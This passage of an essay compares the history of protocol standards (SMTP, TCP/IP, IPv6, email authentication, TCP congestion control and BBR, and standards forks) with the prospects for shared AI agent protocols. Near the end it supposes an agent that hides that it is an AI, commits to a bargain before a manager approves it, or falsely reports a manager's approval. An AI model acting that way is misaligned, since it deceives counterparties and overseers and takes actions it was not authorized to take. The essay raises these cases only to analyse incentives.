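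SMTP then caught up without making anyone switch. In 1992, engineers introduced MIME, a way to encode pictures and other files as text that existing SMTP servers could pass along unchanged. Older programs displayed an attachment as gibberish, but the message still arrived. X.400 lost much of its technical advantage, while SMTP kept its installed base. X.400 has survived in military and aviation messaging, where a separate standard is workable because a limited group of organizations deal mainly with one another and value the standard's formal guarantees.

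Gateways converted messages between email systems, rewriting the addresses and contents of each message as closely as the receiving system's format allowed. Engineers published rules for translating between X.400 and internet mail in 1986, and both MCI Mail and CompuServe opened gateways to the internet in 1989. Conversion lost some information. For example, the receiving system might have no equivalent for a receipt that an X.400 sender had requested.

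Ten mail services need 45 gateways if every pair builds its own, but only ten if each connects to internet mail. Once a service had connected, anyone with an internet address could reach its customers. CompuServe's customers had less reason to leave because they could now email outsiders, but new users also had less reason to join. So gateways probably kept the closed services in business for a while and then helped to make them unnecessary. It is hard to say how much gateways contributed, because cheap internet access arrived at about the same time and would have drawn people to SMTP anyway.

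Many companies ran Lotus Notes or Microsoft Exchange, which had their own ways of moving mail between colleagues, and used SMTP for everyone else. This left email between organizations intact. A group of agents might multi-home in the same way, using a private format among themselves and the shared protocol with outsiders.

### How TCP/IP replaced one standard and outlasted another

The internet's basic protocols are TCP and IP. IP carries packets of data from one network to another, and TCP puts them in order and resends any that go missing. In the 1970s the ARPANET, the US Defense Department's research network, used an older protocol called NCP, which worked within a single network. A computer that switched entirely to TCP/IP would have been unable to communicate with those that still used NCP, so network effects favoured the old protocol.

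The Defense Department settled the matter by setting a deadline. Postel's transition plan, published in November 1981, gave the computers on the network until 1 January 1983 to switch. In the meantime, many ran both protocols, and relay machines passed traffic between computers that had switched and those that hadn't. During 1982 the network's managers blocked NCP, the old protocol, for a day and later for two days, to show sites that hadn't switched that the deadline was firm. A few sites needed extra time after the deadline, but the changeover worked.

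The US Department of Defense could require the switch from NCP to TCP/IP because it was a gatekeeper, a party that many others must connect through and that can refuse a connection. It paid for the network, its contractors ran the equipment that carried the packets, and only a few hundred computers had to change. Network effects played no part in the initial choice of TCP/IP, but they mattered afterwards, because a computer that went back to NCP would have had no other computers to communicate with.

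TCP/IP soon faced a rival with more official support, Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a full set of network protocols that governments and telephone companies developed through the International Organization for Standardization. European governments backed OSI, and from August 1990 the US government required federal agencies to ask for it when they bought new network products. Agencies could buy equipment that supported OSI and still use TCP/IP, and many did. The government dropped the requirement in 1995. As with the British rule on ODF, it was easier to control what offices bought than what their staff used to exchange information.

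Free software helped TCP/IP through the early period, when a standard has too few users to be attractive. The Defense Department paid for a version of TCP/IP for Berkeley Unix, which included it from 1983, and universities that already had a Unix licence could get it cheaply. Programmers could study working code and test their own against it. OSI's specifications were long and cost money, and good implementations were slow to arrive. A format needs a certain number of users before joining is worthwhile (about 200 in the example with a thousand agents). A free program lowers that number by reducing the expense and work of joining.

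The way the internet's engineers set standards may also have helped. *Modularity and the Evolution of the Internet* (Simcoe, 2015) describes how anyone can take part in the Internet Engineering Task Force by attending a meeting or joining a mailing list. The number of task force publications grew steadily from about 1990, as TCP/IP became the standard in practice and the internet became commercial. But openness, free code and a growing number of users all arrived together, and a single history can't show how much each contributed.

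Simcoe stresses the internet's modular design, in which separate parts interact through a few standard interfaces. A web browser maker can rewrite its whole program without consulting a network cable maker. This modularity probably explains why so much could change around TCP/IP while TCP/IP itself stayed in place. The drawback, in Simcoe's account, is that changing a widely used interface usually requires everyone to switch together.

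### IPv6 and the cost of changing a shared standard

IPv6 shows how hard it can be to switch to an incompatible protocol. IPv4, the version of the Internet Protocol that took over in 1983, allows about 4.3 billion addresses, fewer than one per person. Engineers published its successor, IPv6, in December 1995. IPv6 has 2^128 addresses, more than enough for every device, but a computer that uses only IPv6 can't communicate directly with one that uses only IPv4.

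By 2025, three decades later, Google found that slightly less than half of its users reached it over IPv6. The last large blocks of unused IPv4 addresses were allocated in 2011, so the delay wasn't due to a lack of warning.

An operator that moved its network to IPv6 early gained few new partners, because nearly everyone it wanted to reach was still on IPv4. It also had to keep both versions running or pay for translators. A different kind of converter, network address translation, eased the shortage of IPv4 addresses by letting all the phones and laptops in a house share one, with the router keeping track of which device made each request. Address translation complicates some uses, such as direct calls between two homes, but it works well enough that most households have never noticed the shortage.

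Many of the networks that moved to IPv6 had their own reasons. For example, a mobile operator with a hundred million new customers may find IPv6 with translators cheaper than buying scarce IPv4 addresses. Its private benefit is large, and the translators preserve most of its coordination benefit. Most other networks could wait. In 1983 one department could cut off a few hundred computers, but nobody could do the same to the billions of devices that used IPv4 by the time the addresses ran out.

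### How far agents resemble these cases

In all three histories, people changed the software freely but kept the parts that had to work with other people's systems. Developers adapted Sendmail and the Berkeley networking code for many kinds of machines, and their versions still exchanged mail and packets with everyone else's. This is some support for the weak claim, because anyone can copy and modify these programs, as they can open-weight models. Some of that compatibility was inertia, since most of those developers had no reason to want a different packet format. The Euro-Office developers did have a reason to want a different format, so their case is stronger evidence, despite its complications.

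Something other than network effects had to attract each standard's first users. Lotus had a successful product, and TCP/IP had a government that paid for the network and for free code. Agent protocols would need a similar start.

Switching software is easier for agents than for office workers. A person who moves from Word to another program has to learn new commands and repair old templates, which accounts for much of the trouble in the Danish pilot. An agent has no such habits. Its owner can replace the code that formats its orders in an afternoon, perhaps with an AI model writing the new version, and can install it on a thousand agents at once. The habits behind the 46% premium for Lotus menus would therefore matter little among agents. The gain from exchanging files with other people, which Gandal estimated, would still matter, because a supplier must be able to read the order.

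Old files also help keep people on Word, and agents may have fewer of them. A contract from 1998 still has to open correctly, but an order for timber is of little use once the timber has arrived. Orders are also easier to convert than contracts because they consist of a few named fields and their layout doesn't matter.

This makes it easier for a group of agents to leave a common format and to return to it. It also makes it easier to change standards in an orderly way. A company that runs all its own agents can set a date and switch them over, much as the Defense Department did in 1983. Agents with thousands of separate owners are closer to the case of IPv6 adoption. Each owner could update its software in an afternoon, but would gain little until the others had updated theirs.

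## Did a shared protocol make email senders and internet hosts behave well?

SMTP and TCP/IP are both nearly universal, so they offer an older test of the strong claim that the need to stay compatible also makes people follow rules of conduct. Email's main rules are to send only mail that people want and to send it under one's own name. Spammers broke these rules on an enormous scale while still using SMTP. TCP's main rule is to slow down when a link is crowded. Most computers have followed it, but compatibility can't be the reason, since a computer that ignores the rule can still exchange packets with all the others.

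### Spam is valid email

Spammers have as much reason as anyone to follow SMTP correctly, because an advertisement earns nothing unless the recipient's server accepts it. But SMTP has no built-in defence against forgery (*Study on Domain Name System (DNS) Abuse*, 2022), so the sending computer can put any name in the sender field. A criminal can pose as a timber supplier and ask a furniture maker to pay its next invoice into a new account, and the forged message will be as well formed as a real one. The size of the network keeps honest users on SMTP, but it also attracts spammers, because every new mailbox is another target.

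Until the late 1990s, many mail servers were open relays, meaning they would pass on messages even when neither the sender nor the recipient was one of their users. Relaying had been useful when messages often needed several hops to arrive, and mail software commonly came with it switched on. Spammers would send a relay one message with a long list of recipients, and the relay would deliver it to all of them. The Internet Engineering Task Force called this theft of service in its anti-spam advice, and added that suing was very difficult when the spammer and the recipients were in the United States and the relay was in Sweden.

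Server operators began to refuse connections instead. The engineers Dave Rand and Paul Vixie started a list of addresses that had sent spam, and other blocklists followed, some of which included any server that a test showed to be open. When a computer connects to deliver mail, the receiving server looks up that computer's numerical address on the list and can refuse the connection if the address is there. An organization whose relay was listed would find its own staff's ordinary mail bouncing, and could usually fix the problem by changing a setting.

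Hoffman (2002), in *Allowing Relaying in SMTP*, reported five surveys of mail servers that relay messages between outsiders. Each survey tried to send such a message through a random sample of 500 servers. In January 1998, 51.8% of the servers delivered it. The share fell to 17.6% in July 1999 and 6.4% in January 2001, and in August 2002 two of the 500 servers delivered it. The samples came from subscribers to an email trade association's mailing lists, whose servers were probably better run than most. But LinuxSecurity's *Open relay spam is dying out* reports that a British security firm found an even steeper fall among corporate servers, from 91% in 1997 to 1% a few years later.

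Blocklists were only part of the reason. Relaying spam wasted a server owner's time and money, so many owners would have wanted to stop anyway. From version 8.9, released in 1998, Sendmail also blocked relaying for strangers by default. Sendmail was running on 63% of the .net mail servers that the programmer D. J. Bernstein surveyed in May of that year. Anyone who upgraded closed their relay, even if they had never thought about it. The surveys can't separate the effect of the new default from that of the blocklists.

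Spam kept increasing anyway, though it might have increased faster if the relays had stayed open. Hoffman therefore went too far in concluding from the increase that the amount of spam was unrelated to the number of open relays. But spammers plainly had other routes, such as hijacked home computers. A participant in a 1998 discussion at RIPE, a forum for European network operators, had also warned that a spammer needs only one open relay.

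The blocklists worked on relay owners because those owners risked losing legitimate mail and gained almost nothing by keeping their relays open. Spammers lost almost nothing by being listed, since they could move to another address. Both results fit the earlier condition that an agent obeys only if its expected loss from exclusion exceeds its gain from breaking the rule.

### SPF, DKIM and DMARC

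Exclusion could matter to senders only if receivers could identify them, so engineers added three checks to email. All three use the Domain Name System (DNS), the public directory that translates names such as example.com into numerical addresses.

With the Sender Policy Framework (SPF), the timber supplier publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. A receiving server takes the domain from the return address given in the SMTP exchange, looks up that domain's list and checks whether the connecting computer is on it. But the return address needn't match the "From" line that a person reads, so a forger can use their own domain in the return address and put the supplier's in the "From" line.

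Under DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), the supplier's server uses a secret key to add a digital signature to each message. The receiver checks the signature against a public key in the supplier's DNS records. A valid signature shows that someone with the signing domain's secret key signed the message and that nobody has changed the signed parts since. The signing domain may again differ from the one in the "From" line.

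Under Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance (DMARC), a message passes only if SPF or DKIM succeeds for a domain that matches the one in the "From" line. That domain's owner also publishes a policy asking receivers to take no action on messages that fail ("none"), treat them as suspicious ("quarantine") or refuse them ("reject").

A spammer can pass all three checks by registering a domain and setting it up properly, because the checks establish which domain sent a message but not whether anyone wanted it. They do let receivers attach a reputation to each domain, and a new domain starts with a poor one.

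Adoption was slow, especially of DMARC. *Lazy Gatekeepers* (2025) collects surveys of the million most popular domains, in which the share using SPF rose from 36.7% in 2014 to 73.6% in 2020, and the share using DMARC rose from 0.5% in 2014 to 5.1% in 2018. *Towards the Adoption of Anti-spoofing Protocols* (2017) attributes part of the delay to a network effect, since the main benefits arrive only after enough domains have joined. As long as most legitimate mail is unauthenticated, receivers can't reject unauthenticated mail without losing legitimate messages, so senders lose little by not adopting the protocols. The paper concludes that adoption would need outside incentives.

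Governments and large mail companies later supplied them. In 2017 the US government ordered its civilian agencies to adopt all three checks and to set DMARC to "reject". *The Coverage Gap* (2026) reports that DMARC adoption among those agencies rose from about 14% to over 91% in eighteen months. In 2022 Google used its position as a gatekeeper to begin requiring some form of authentication for all mail to Gmail. The number of unauthenticated messages that Gmail users received fell by 75%, according to Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*.

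Google and Yahoo then introduced stricter rules in February 2024. Google's rules apply to bulk senders, those sending about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts. According to Suped's *What are the recent changes to Google's bulk sender guidelines*, these senders must use SPF and DKIM, publish a DMARC policy of at least "none", encrypt the connection and let people unsubscribe with one click. They must also avoid sending unwanted mail, which Google judges partly by how often recipients report it as spam. This last requirement directly concerns conduct, and Google can enforce it because it sees what happens in recipients' mailboxes.

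Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* counted 2.5 million domains that newly adopted authentication or DMARC in the first sixty days of 2024, including more than half a million of the top ten million domains. Valimail, which sells authentication services, also relays Google's own results for the year. Gmail users received 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages, a drop of 65%, and 50% more bulk senders followed good security practice.

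These impressive figures count unauthenticated mail, much of which comes from honest senders with badly configured servers, so they don't show how far spam fell. A domain's owner can also comply with a policy of "none", without asking anyone to refuse forgeries. Google stepped up enforcement from November 2025, and mail that fails the requirements now faces temporary or permanent rejection, according to its *Email sender guidelines FAQ*.

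In the example of the thousand agents, about a hundred partners had to refuse a rule-breaker before it lost as much as it had gained. Google can refuse a sender on behalf of more than a billion mailboxes at once. A shop that Google refuses can't email its customers at their Gmail addresses, and the same would be true if a different protocol had won.

### What the rules cost small mail operators

Small operators have complained about such rules since the first blocklists. In 1999, on the NANOG mailing list for network operators, Roeland Meyer described trying to run a secure email service for outside customers, which needed a server that relayed their mail. He wrote that the people closing relays ignored valid business uses. Another operator replied that there was no longer any excuse for an open relay, because operators could now require users to log in. The reply was technically sound, but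 it left the small firm with the extra work.

Some blocklists went further and covered whole ranges of addresses that internet providers assign to homes and small offices, so someone running a mail server at home could be listed without ever having sent spam. Legitimate mail can also fail authentication. Forwarding a message can make it fail SPF, because the forwarding server isn't on the original sender's list of authorized servers, and a mailing list that adds a footer can break a DKIM signature.

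Most small senders fall below Google's threshold for the full set of requirements, but Google adds up all the mail from one primary domain, so a firm that sends 2,500 messages from its main address and 2,500 from a subdomain counts as a bulk sender. In a survey by the email company Mailgun, 36.9% of senders said they were unfamiliar with the rules. Senders can have a large company such as Google or Microsoft run their email and handle the configuration, but this gives the gatekeepers an even larger share of the network.

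### How senders share a crowded link

TCP's conduct rule was a response to a series of congestion collapses on the internet in 1986, in which the network delivered less useful data as traffic grew. Van Jacobson, who designed the remedy, recalled that the speed between two sites in Berkeley a few hundred yards apart fell from 32,000 bits per second to 40. When packets reach a router faster than it can send them on, they wait in a queue, and once the queue is full the router drops any more that arrive. Computers were resending packets that were merely late, and these duplicates, all valid TCP packets, filled the links and delayed everything further.

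Under Jacobson's remedy, each sender limits how many packets it can have in transit at once. It raises this limit, called the window, by about one packet after each round trip without a loss, and halves it when it detects a loss.

Suppose two senders share a link that can hold 100 packets, and the first has a window of 80 and the second a window of 20. The link is full, so both lose a packet and halve their windows, to 40 and 10. Each then adds one packet per round trip until the link is full again, at 65 and 35. After the next loss and recovery, the windows are 57.5 and 42.5. The gap between them halves each time, from 60 to 30 to 15, so the senders approach equal shares without communicating with each other.

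If the first sender instead cuts its window by only a tenth after a loss, while the second still halves its own, they settle into a cycle in which the first has about 83 packets and the second 17 whenever the link fills up. The first then drops to 75 and the second to 8.3, each gains 8.3, and the cycle repeats. Changing that one number gives the first sender five times as much of the link as the second when the link is full. The first sender's packets have exactly the same format as before, and nothing about them would make the receiving computer reject them.

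If all senders act selfishly, they may all end up worse off. Park's lecture notes, *Congestion Control*, illustrate this with a prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperative senders get 5 megabits per second each. If only one is selfish, it gets 9 and the other gets 1. If both are selfish, they get 3 each.

In *Selfish Behavior and Stability of the Internet*, Akella, Seshan and colleagues (2002) used analysis and simulation to study what happens when every sender adjusts its congestion control to get as much throughput as it can. With the older Reno version of TCP and simple first-come, first-served queues, the resulting Nash equilibria were reasonably efficient. A Reno sender that lost several packets at once often had to stop and wait for a timer, so sending too aggressively tended to slow the sender down. Newer versions can resend just the missing packets, which helps each user but weakens this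 restraint on aggressive sending, and with them the equilibria were very inefficient.

*Congestion Control Principles* (Floyd, 2000) warned that vendors could advertise a "faster TCP" that was merely more aggressive, and that rivals could respond with aggressive versions of their own until the internet was permanently congested. Browsers could get the same advantage without changing TCP by opening several connections at once. Floyd called a sender "TCP-compatible" if it slows down as a standard TCP sender would. The term describes how a sender behaves, so a sender that isn't TCP-compatible can still connect to everyone.

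One of Floyd's simulations shows how much damage a single sender can do. Three TCP senders shared a link with a fourth sender that never slowed down, and the fourth sender's packets then had to cross a much narrower link. When the fourth sender sent at 8.8% of the shared link's capacity, 95.5% of that capacity carried packets that reached their destination. When it sent at 131.5%, that share fell to 10.7%. The fourth sender still delivered only 8.4%, the most its narrow link could carry, so it gained nothing by crowding out the others.

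### BBR, an altered sender that stayed compatible

In 2016 Google published BBR, a new way to control congestion, and soon used it for YouTube. Older methods such as Reno and CUBIC slow down when a packet is lost. The first version of BBR instead relied on estimates of available capacity and round-trip time, and largely ignored losses. Only the sender needs BBR, so Google could install it on its own servers without asking viewers to change anything. BBR therefore resembles a modified agent that keeps using the shared protocol.

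In tests, one BBR connection took about 40% of a link even against 16 CUBIC connections, leaving each of those less than 4%. An equal split would have given each connection about 6%. In *Modeling BBR's Interactions with Loss-Based Congestion Control*, Ware, Mukerjee and colleagues traced this to a limit that Google had meant as a safety measure. BBR caps its packets in transit at twice its estimated capacity multiplied by its estimated round-trip time.

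In their simplest model, the link's queue holds q packets, the older senders' packets fill a share p of it, and BBR gets the remaining 1 − p of the link's capacity, c. About every ten seconds, BBR almost stops sending to measure the round-trip time without its own packets in the queue. The older senders' packets are still there, so it measures a delay of pq/c. Its limit is then 2 × (1 − p)c × pq/c, or 2p(1 − p)q packets. BBR's share grows until its own packets, (1 − p)q, reach this limit, which happens when p = 1/2. BBR therefore gets half the link's capacity, or somewhat less once the pauses are counted. This result doesn't depend on the number of older senders, so BBR's share doesn't shrink as more of them arrive.

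Ware and colleagues also changed the multiplier in the limit from 2 to 4. The model then predicts that BBR will take up to three quarters of the link, and in their test it did. A sender's owner can make this change on their own.

Google revised BBR after criticism from researchers and the press. The second version, from 2019, reacts to packet losses and tends to get less than its fair share of bandwidth against CUBIC. The third, from 2023, probes for capacity more aggressively, partly because the second had been getting too little bandwidth. *BBR's Sharing Behavior with CUBIC and Reno* (Sarpkaya, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) found that the third version came close to a fair share where routers had short queues, but got less than its share against CUBIC where queues were long. Other tests, with longer round trips, had found that it dominated CUBIC in short queues. *A Control-Theoretic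 Perspective on BBR/CUBIC Congestion-Control Competition* (2025) also finds that the third version takes more than its share, and concludes that no version is perfectly fair.

A user's experience depends on more than the algorithm. In *Prudentia*, Philip, Athapathu and colleagues (2024) ran pairs of popular services side by side over a controlled link. They defined a fair share as an equal split, with whatever one service can't use going to the other. The losing service got 72% of its fair share on average. YouTube was among the least aggressive services despite using BBR, and on a slow link most of its competitors got more than their fair share. The file-sharing service Mega was the worst, and left one competitor with 16% of its fair share. Mega opens five connections at once, the tactic Floyd had described in browsers more than twenty years earlier.

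Google repaired BBR, but Mega had not changed its behaviour by the time Philip, Seshan and colleagues wrote *Congestion Safety Audits for Internet Services*. They state that nothing stops a sender from deliberately taking more than its share. They propose a standard set of tests that companies could use to show that they had at least tried to be fair.

### Why most computers stayed polite, and whether agents would

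Most people have never chosen a congestion control method and use the one that came with their operating system. Jacobson's rule spread this way, and for years nearly every internet sender used some version of it. CUBIC is now the default in most Linux systems. *Should BBR be the default TCP Congestion Control Protocol?* (Abreu, Bergeron and Aneja, 2025) says the wider community of Linux developers chooses the default, with no single body in charge, and lists fairness to existing connections among the criteria. At most a few thousand engineers have therefore decided how billions of devices behave, and they can also loosen the rule for everyone. After a loss, CUBIC cuts its window by about 30%, while Reno cuts it by half, and hardly any users noticed the change.

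Most senders also gain little by cheating. In *How I Learned to Stop Worrying About CCA Contention*, Brown, Kothari and colleagues (2023) argue that two connections rarely compete in a way that gives the more aggressive one an advantage. Internet providers limit each customer to the speed they pay for and often keep customers' traffic apart. Most connections end before congestion control has much effect, and a video stream needs only a limited amount of capacity. The researchers started with 4,133 speed-test connections that had enough data to analyse, and only 35 remained after they excluded those probably limited by a cellular network or the computers at either end. They acknowledge that such data can't show what a more aggressive sender would have gained, so the evidence is only suggestive.

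The companies with the most traffic may be showing less restraint. Brown and colleagues note that some firms have developed more aggressive congestion control methods and kept the details private. *Principles for Internet Congestion Management* (2024) describes the old norm of sharing fairly with TCP as increasingly ignored, and proposes that the network divide up capacity regardless of the methods senders use. Floyd and Fall (1999), in *Promoting the Use of End-to-End Congestion Control in the Internet*, also wanted routers to identify and restrict greedy senders.

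Defaults should matter for agents too, because many owners will keep whatever approval step their model and scaffold came with. Also, only a few developers set the defaults that matter, at least for now. Owners can fine-tune an open-weight model, but being easy to alter doesn't by itself lead to bad conduct. An administrator can change the congestion control on a Linux server with a single command, and few do.

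The difference is how much the owner gains. A household wouldn't notice if its laptop took a slightly larger share of a link for two seconds, but the furniture maker would notice if its agent got timber 3% cheaper by hiding that it was an AI or by committing to a bargain before a manager had approved it. If TCP is a guide, the owners who alter their agents' conduct will mostly be those with enough business to make it worthwhile, just as Google and Mega had enough traffic to make altering TCP worthwhile.

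Preventing users from interfering with each other would solve only part of the problem. A supplier's website can limit how many requests each customer's agent makes per minute, much as an internet provider limits a household's speed, so agents that try to overuse the site do little harm to other customers. But a limit wouldn't stop an agent from falsely reporting a manager's approval. Signing the agent's messages wouldn't either, because a signature could prove that the order came from the furniture maker but not that anyone there had read it.

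## Why have some standards split despite network effects?

Many standards with strong network effects have split, some for a year and others for half a century. In Simcoe and Watson's model, a standard forks when one side wants incompatibility, fragments when parties back rival candidates, and splinters when many parties choose separately.

### Microsoft's additions to HTML and Java

HTML is the language of web pages, and a page that follows the standard should work in any browser. Netscape's Navigator took an early lead among browsers in 1994. Microsoft, which dominated operating systems, saw programs that worked the same way on any computer as a threat to Windows. Simcoe and Watson cite a 1995 memo in which Bill Gates wrote that he wanted one of Microsoft's own document technologies to become the usual way of sharing rich documents online.

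Microsoft released Internet Explorer that August, bundled it with Windows and pushed computer makers to install it. Internet Explorer's share of browser use rose from just over 3% in 1996 to about 90% in the early 2000s. Meanwhile, Microsoft and Netscape each added HTML features that the other's browser lacked. Websites carried badges such as "Best Viewed With Netscape Navigator", and many developers had to write their pages twice.

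Sun Microsystems designed the Java programming language to let one program run on any operating system. Microsoft left some components out of its version and added Windows-only extensions to its tools for programmers. Microsoft argued that it was only optimizing Java for Windows, but the judge in the US government's antitrust case found its actions inconsistent with that explanation. Critics called the strategy "embrace, extend and extinguish", in which a company adopts an open standard, adds extras that rivals can't or won't copy, and relies on its existing users to make the extended version the de facto standard.

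Simcoe and Watson class this as a contested fork. Netscape and Sun gained from compatibility (a positive c), while Microsoft lost from it (a negative c). The label fits Netscape imperfectly, because Netscape was also adding private features. The firm with a negative c needn't lead the market in which the standard is used. In 1995 Microsoft had hardly any browser users and was protecting its position in operating systems.

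The threat to HTML faded partly because of two groups that could not force anyone to comply. The World Wide Web Consortium published common specifications, and the Web Standards Project, founded in 1998, published tests that showed where each browser departed from them.

### AOL and the messaging wars

In June 1999 AOL owned the only significant instant messaging services. Microsoft launched MSN Messenger the next month and let its users exchange messages with AOL's, without AOL's permission. AOL blocked the connection, which is how a firm with a negative c should behave. According to Engadget's *Here's how Microsoft tried to win the early instant messaging wars* (2014), the former Microsoft developer David Auerbach recalled a period when AOL would break the link by morning and Microsoft would fix it by evening.

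AOL won by exploiting a buffer overrun in its own program, a security flaw that can let an outsider run code on a user's computer. Microsoft couldn't work around this. Internet News' *Microsoft Concedes to AOL in Messaging War* reports that Microsoft gave up with version 2.0 of MSN Messenger and said AOL was putting its own users at risk. AOL had also called Microsoft's entry a security threat, but it offered independent internet providers access to its 43 million users if they signed a co-branding deal, according to Internet News' *Messenger Wars Continue Between Microsoft, AOL*.

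The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) attached a messaging condition when it approved AOL's merger with Time Warner in January 2001. Faulhaber notes in *Network effects and merger analysis* that the condition applied to future generations of the service, not the existing one. AOL couldn't offer advanced video messaging over Time Warner's broadband lines until it had connected with rivals. It could go on blocking their text messages, although regulators are often said to have forced it to open up.

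The FCC's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2003), which lifted the condition, gives AOL's share of users as 75.3% in March 2000, 61.5% that December and 58.5% in February 2003. Most of the fall came before the condition existed. Simcoe and Watson attribute the end of the fork to outside changes, including the condition and new products such as WhatsApp and the messaging features of social networks. The share figures suggest that the competitors mattered more than the condition. Between 2003 and 2007, several companies agreed to connect their services, but by the end of the decade people had plenty of other ways to send a message.

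It is also surprising that the market didn't tip to AOL, which started with nearly every user and kept its rivals out. The programs were free, so people could use more than one, and the FCC considered one estimate that 20% of AOL's users also had another messaging service. A program called Trillian could connect to several networks at once. Microsoft and Yahoo didn't link their services to each other either, though each was much smaller than AOL. The FCC inferred that both felt strong enough alone. If so, a firm can prefer incompatibility even when it isn't the market leader.

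### Google Talk leaves the open network

Google was a newcomer to messaging when it launched Google Talk in 2005. The service used XMPP, an open protocol that supports federation, meaning that servers belonging to different organizations can exchange messages, much as mail servers do. From 2006 a Google user could chat with someone on a university's XMPP server, or on one that a hobbyist ran at home.

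In 2013 Google introduced a replacement, Hangouts, which didn't federate. People who stayed on independent servers lost touch with friends who moved to Hangouts, and Google shut down what remained of the old federation in 2017. Google complained that other large companies had not opened their networks in return, and Larry Page, then its chief executive, objected that Microsoft had just connected its service to Google's chat without allowing the reverse. Spam from outside servers had also been a nuisance, and a private protocol let Google add features without waiting for anyone else.

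In the model's terms, Google's coordination benefit had shrunk. A service with few users gains a lot from connecting them to people on other services, but by 2013 Google had hundreds of millions of account holders and the independent servers had few users. The result looks like a stable fork. The independent operators objected, but they had no equivalent of Microsoft's team of engineers to keep up with a protocol that Google could change at will. Google could also move its users together, so none of them had to leave alone.

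### The modems of 1997

In February 1997 two groups of manufacturers began selling modems that could nearly double the speed of dial-up internet access, to 56 kilobits per second. US Robotics sold a design called X2, and a group led by Rockwell sold K56Flex. The two designs worked about equally well, but a customer whose modem and internet provider used different ones got the old speed of 33 kilobits per second at best.

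This was a case of fragmentation. Both groups wanted a single standard, but each held patents on its own design, which made the private benefit, b, large. Buyers hesitated, and by October about half of providers had adopted neither design. The largest, including AOL and AT&T, were still waiting.

In *Coordination vs. Differentiation in a Standards War*, Augereau, Greenstein and Rysman (2004) studied 2,233 providers in about 2,300 local calling areas. They found that providers in the same area were split more evenly between the two designs than they would have been if each had chosen at random. Tipping should have produced agreement at least within each town, since customers almost always dialled a local number.

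The likely reason is competition between providers. A provider that chose the same design as its neighbour had to compete for the same modem owners, while one that chose the other design had a group of customers to itself. Augereau and colleagues also cite later adoption as evidence. In the 152 areas where K56Flex led in July, X2 won more of the new adopters over the next three months in 67 and K56Flex in only 20. This is weaker evidence than the even splits, because X2 more often stayed ahead where it had led.

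The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, announced agreement on a third design, V.90, in February 1998. It combined technology from both camps, and many owners could upgrade their modems with new software. Sales then rose strongly. US Robotics accepted V.90 quickly, having secured the inclusion of a good deal of its own patented technology. The union couldn't order anyone to use V.90, but it gave both sides a standard they could accept without adopting the other's product.

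### The Unix wars

Unix is the closest of these cases to open-weight models. AT&T's Bell Laboratories developed the operating system in the early 1970s, when an antitrust settlement barred AT&T from the computer business. AT&T therefore licensed the source code cheaply and without support, and users changed it to fit their needs. In 1977, Bill Joy, a graduate student at Berkeley, released the first version of a branch that became a major rival to AT&T's.

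In the 1980s dozens of manufacturers sold computers with their own variants of Unix, most of which derived from either the Berkeley branch or AT&T's System V. Customers and programmers wanted the variants to be compatible, but a distinctive variant could set a manufacturer's machines apart. Simcoe and Watson describe the two branches as stable forks and the manufacturers' variants as fragmentation within each.

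An attempt to reunite the branches started another fight. AT&T invested in Sun in 1987, and Sun agreed to base its future system on System V. Competitors including IBM, Hewlett-Packard and Digital Equipment feared that this would give AT&T and Sun an unfair advantage, so in 1988 they formed the Open Software Foundation to build a Unix without AT&T's code. Only Digital ever produced a complete version of it. By the time the two camps joined forces in 1993, Windows was taking over the growing desktop market and Linux offered a free alternative to both camps' systems.

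Many people modified Unix and their versions became incompatible, but mostly in which programs would run on which machine. Computers with different kinds of Unix could still exchange mail and files once they supported TCP/IP, and most came to support it. The split may therefore count less against the weak claim than it seems to.

### Fifty years of railway gauges

A railway's gauge is the distance between its rails, and a train built for one gauge can't normally run on another. *The Standardization of Track Gauge on North American Railways, 1830-1890* traces the early variety of gauges to engineers who used whatever gauge they knew. The promoters of one Ohio railway reportedly bought a locomotive because they liked its whistle and then built their track to fit it. That line's gauge, 4 feet 10 inches, spread through most of the state.

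New railway lines were usually built to the same gauge as neighbouring lines, so there were network effects, but they were local. They produced regions that each used a single gauge, incompatible with that of adjacent regions. By the mid-1860s the eastern half of North America had nine such regions. From an average point on the network, a train could reach only about 18% of the continent's track without encountering a change of gauge.

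Simcoe and Watson treat the variety in US railroad gauges as splintering, because most of it came from separate decisions made before anyone expected a national network. In a few cases, the incompatibility was deliberate. The promoters of New York's Erie Railroad chose a six-foot gauge partly to keep traffic from being diverted to other states, and North Carolina outlawed the five-foot Southern gauge to steer trade towards its own ports.

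Converters such as steam hoists made the borders between track gauges tolerable. A hoist lifted each car so that workers could change its wheels, but the car then had to run slowly and might tip over on curves. These delays became more costly as trade between regions grew after the Civil War. Large companies bought or leased connecting lines and converted them, and sometimes one railway paid another to convert. By 1880 a train could reach 65% of the network without a change of gauge.

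The South remained the main exception until 1886. Its railways stopped their trains on 30 May and, over about 36 hours, workers moved one rail three inches inwards along 13,000 miles of track. Gross (2019), in *Collusive Investments in Technological Compatibility*, stresses that these railways belonged to a cartel that had fixed freight rates since 1875. A line on the region's border would have gained little by converting alone, because the break in gauge would only have moved to its other end, and a line in the interior would have been worse off. The cartel let them convert together, and its fixed prices assured them that they could recover the cost.

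Gross's estimates imply that, on the shortest route studied (about 500 miles), rail freight rose by 50% and competing steamship freight fell by 30%. But total shipments on the routes studied didn't noticeably increase through 1890, and the cartel's prices didn't fall. Shippers got more convenient service, while the railways kept the savings. The South had used a separate gauge for about fifty years, even though the conversion took two days.

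### Android and the contracts against forks

Android, Google's phone operating system, is open source, so manufacturers can alter it freely. But a version that couldn't run existing apps would be hard to sell, which gives manufacturers a reason to keep it compatible. Amazon altered it anyway for its Kindle Fire tablets and supplied its own app store. Google had also been accused of forking Java to make Android.

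Google used contracts as well as network effects to keep Android phones compatible. A manufacturer that wanted Google's app store and search app on its phones had to sign an "anti-fragmentation agreement", in which it promised not to sell any device with an incompatible version of Android. A company that sold ordinary Android phones therefore couldn't also sell one with Amazon's version. In 2012 Acer called off the launch of a phone that used an operating system from the Chinese company Alibaba, after Google objected that the system was an incompatible version of Android.

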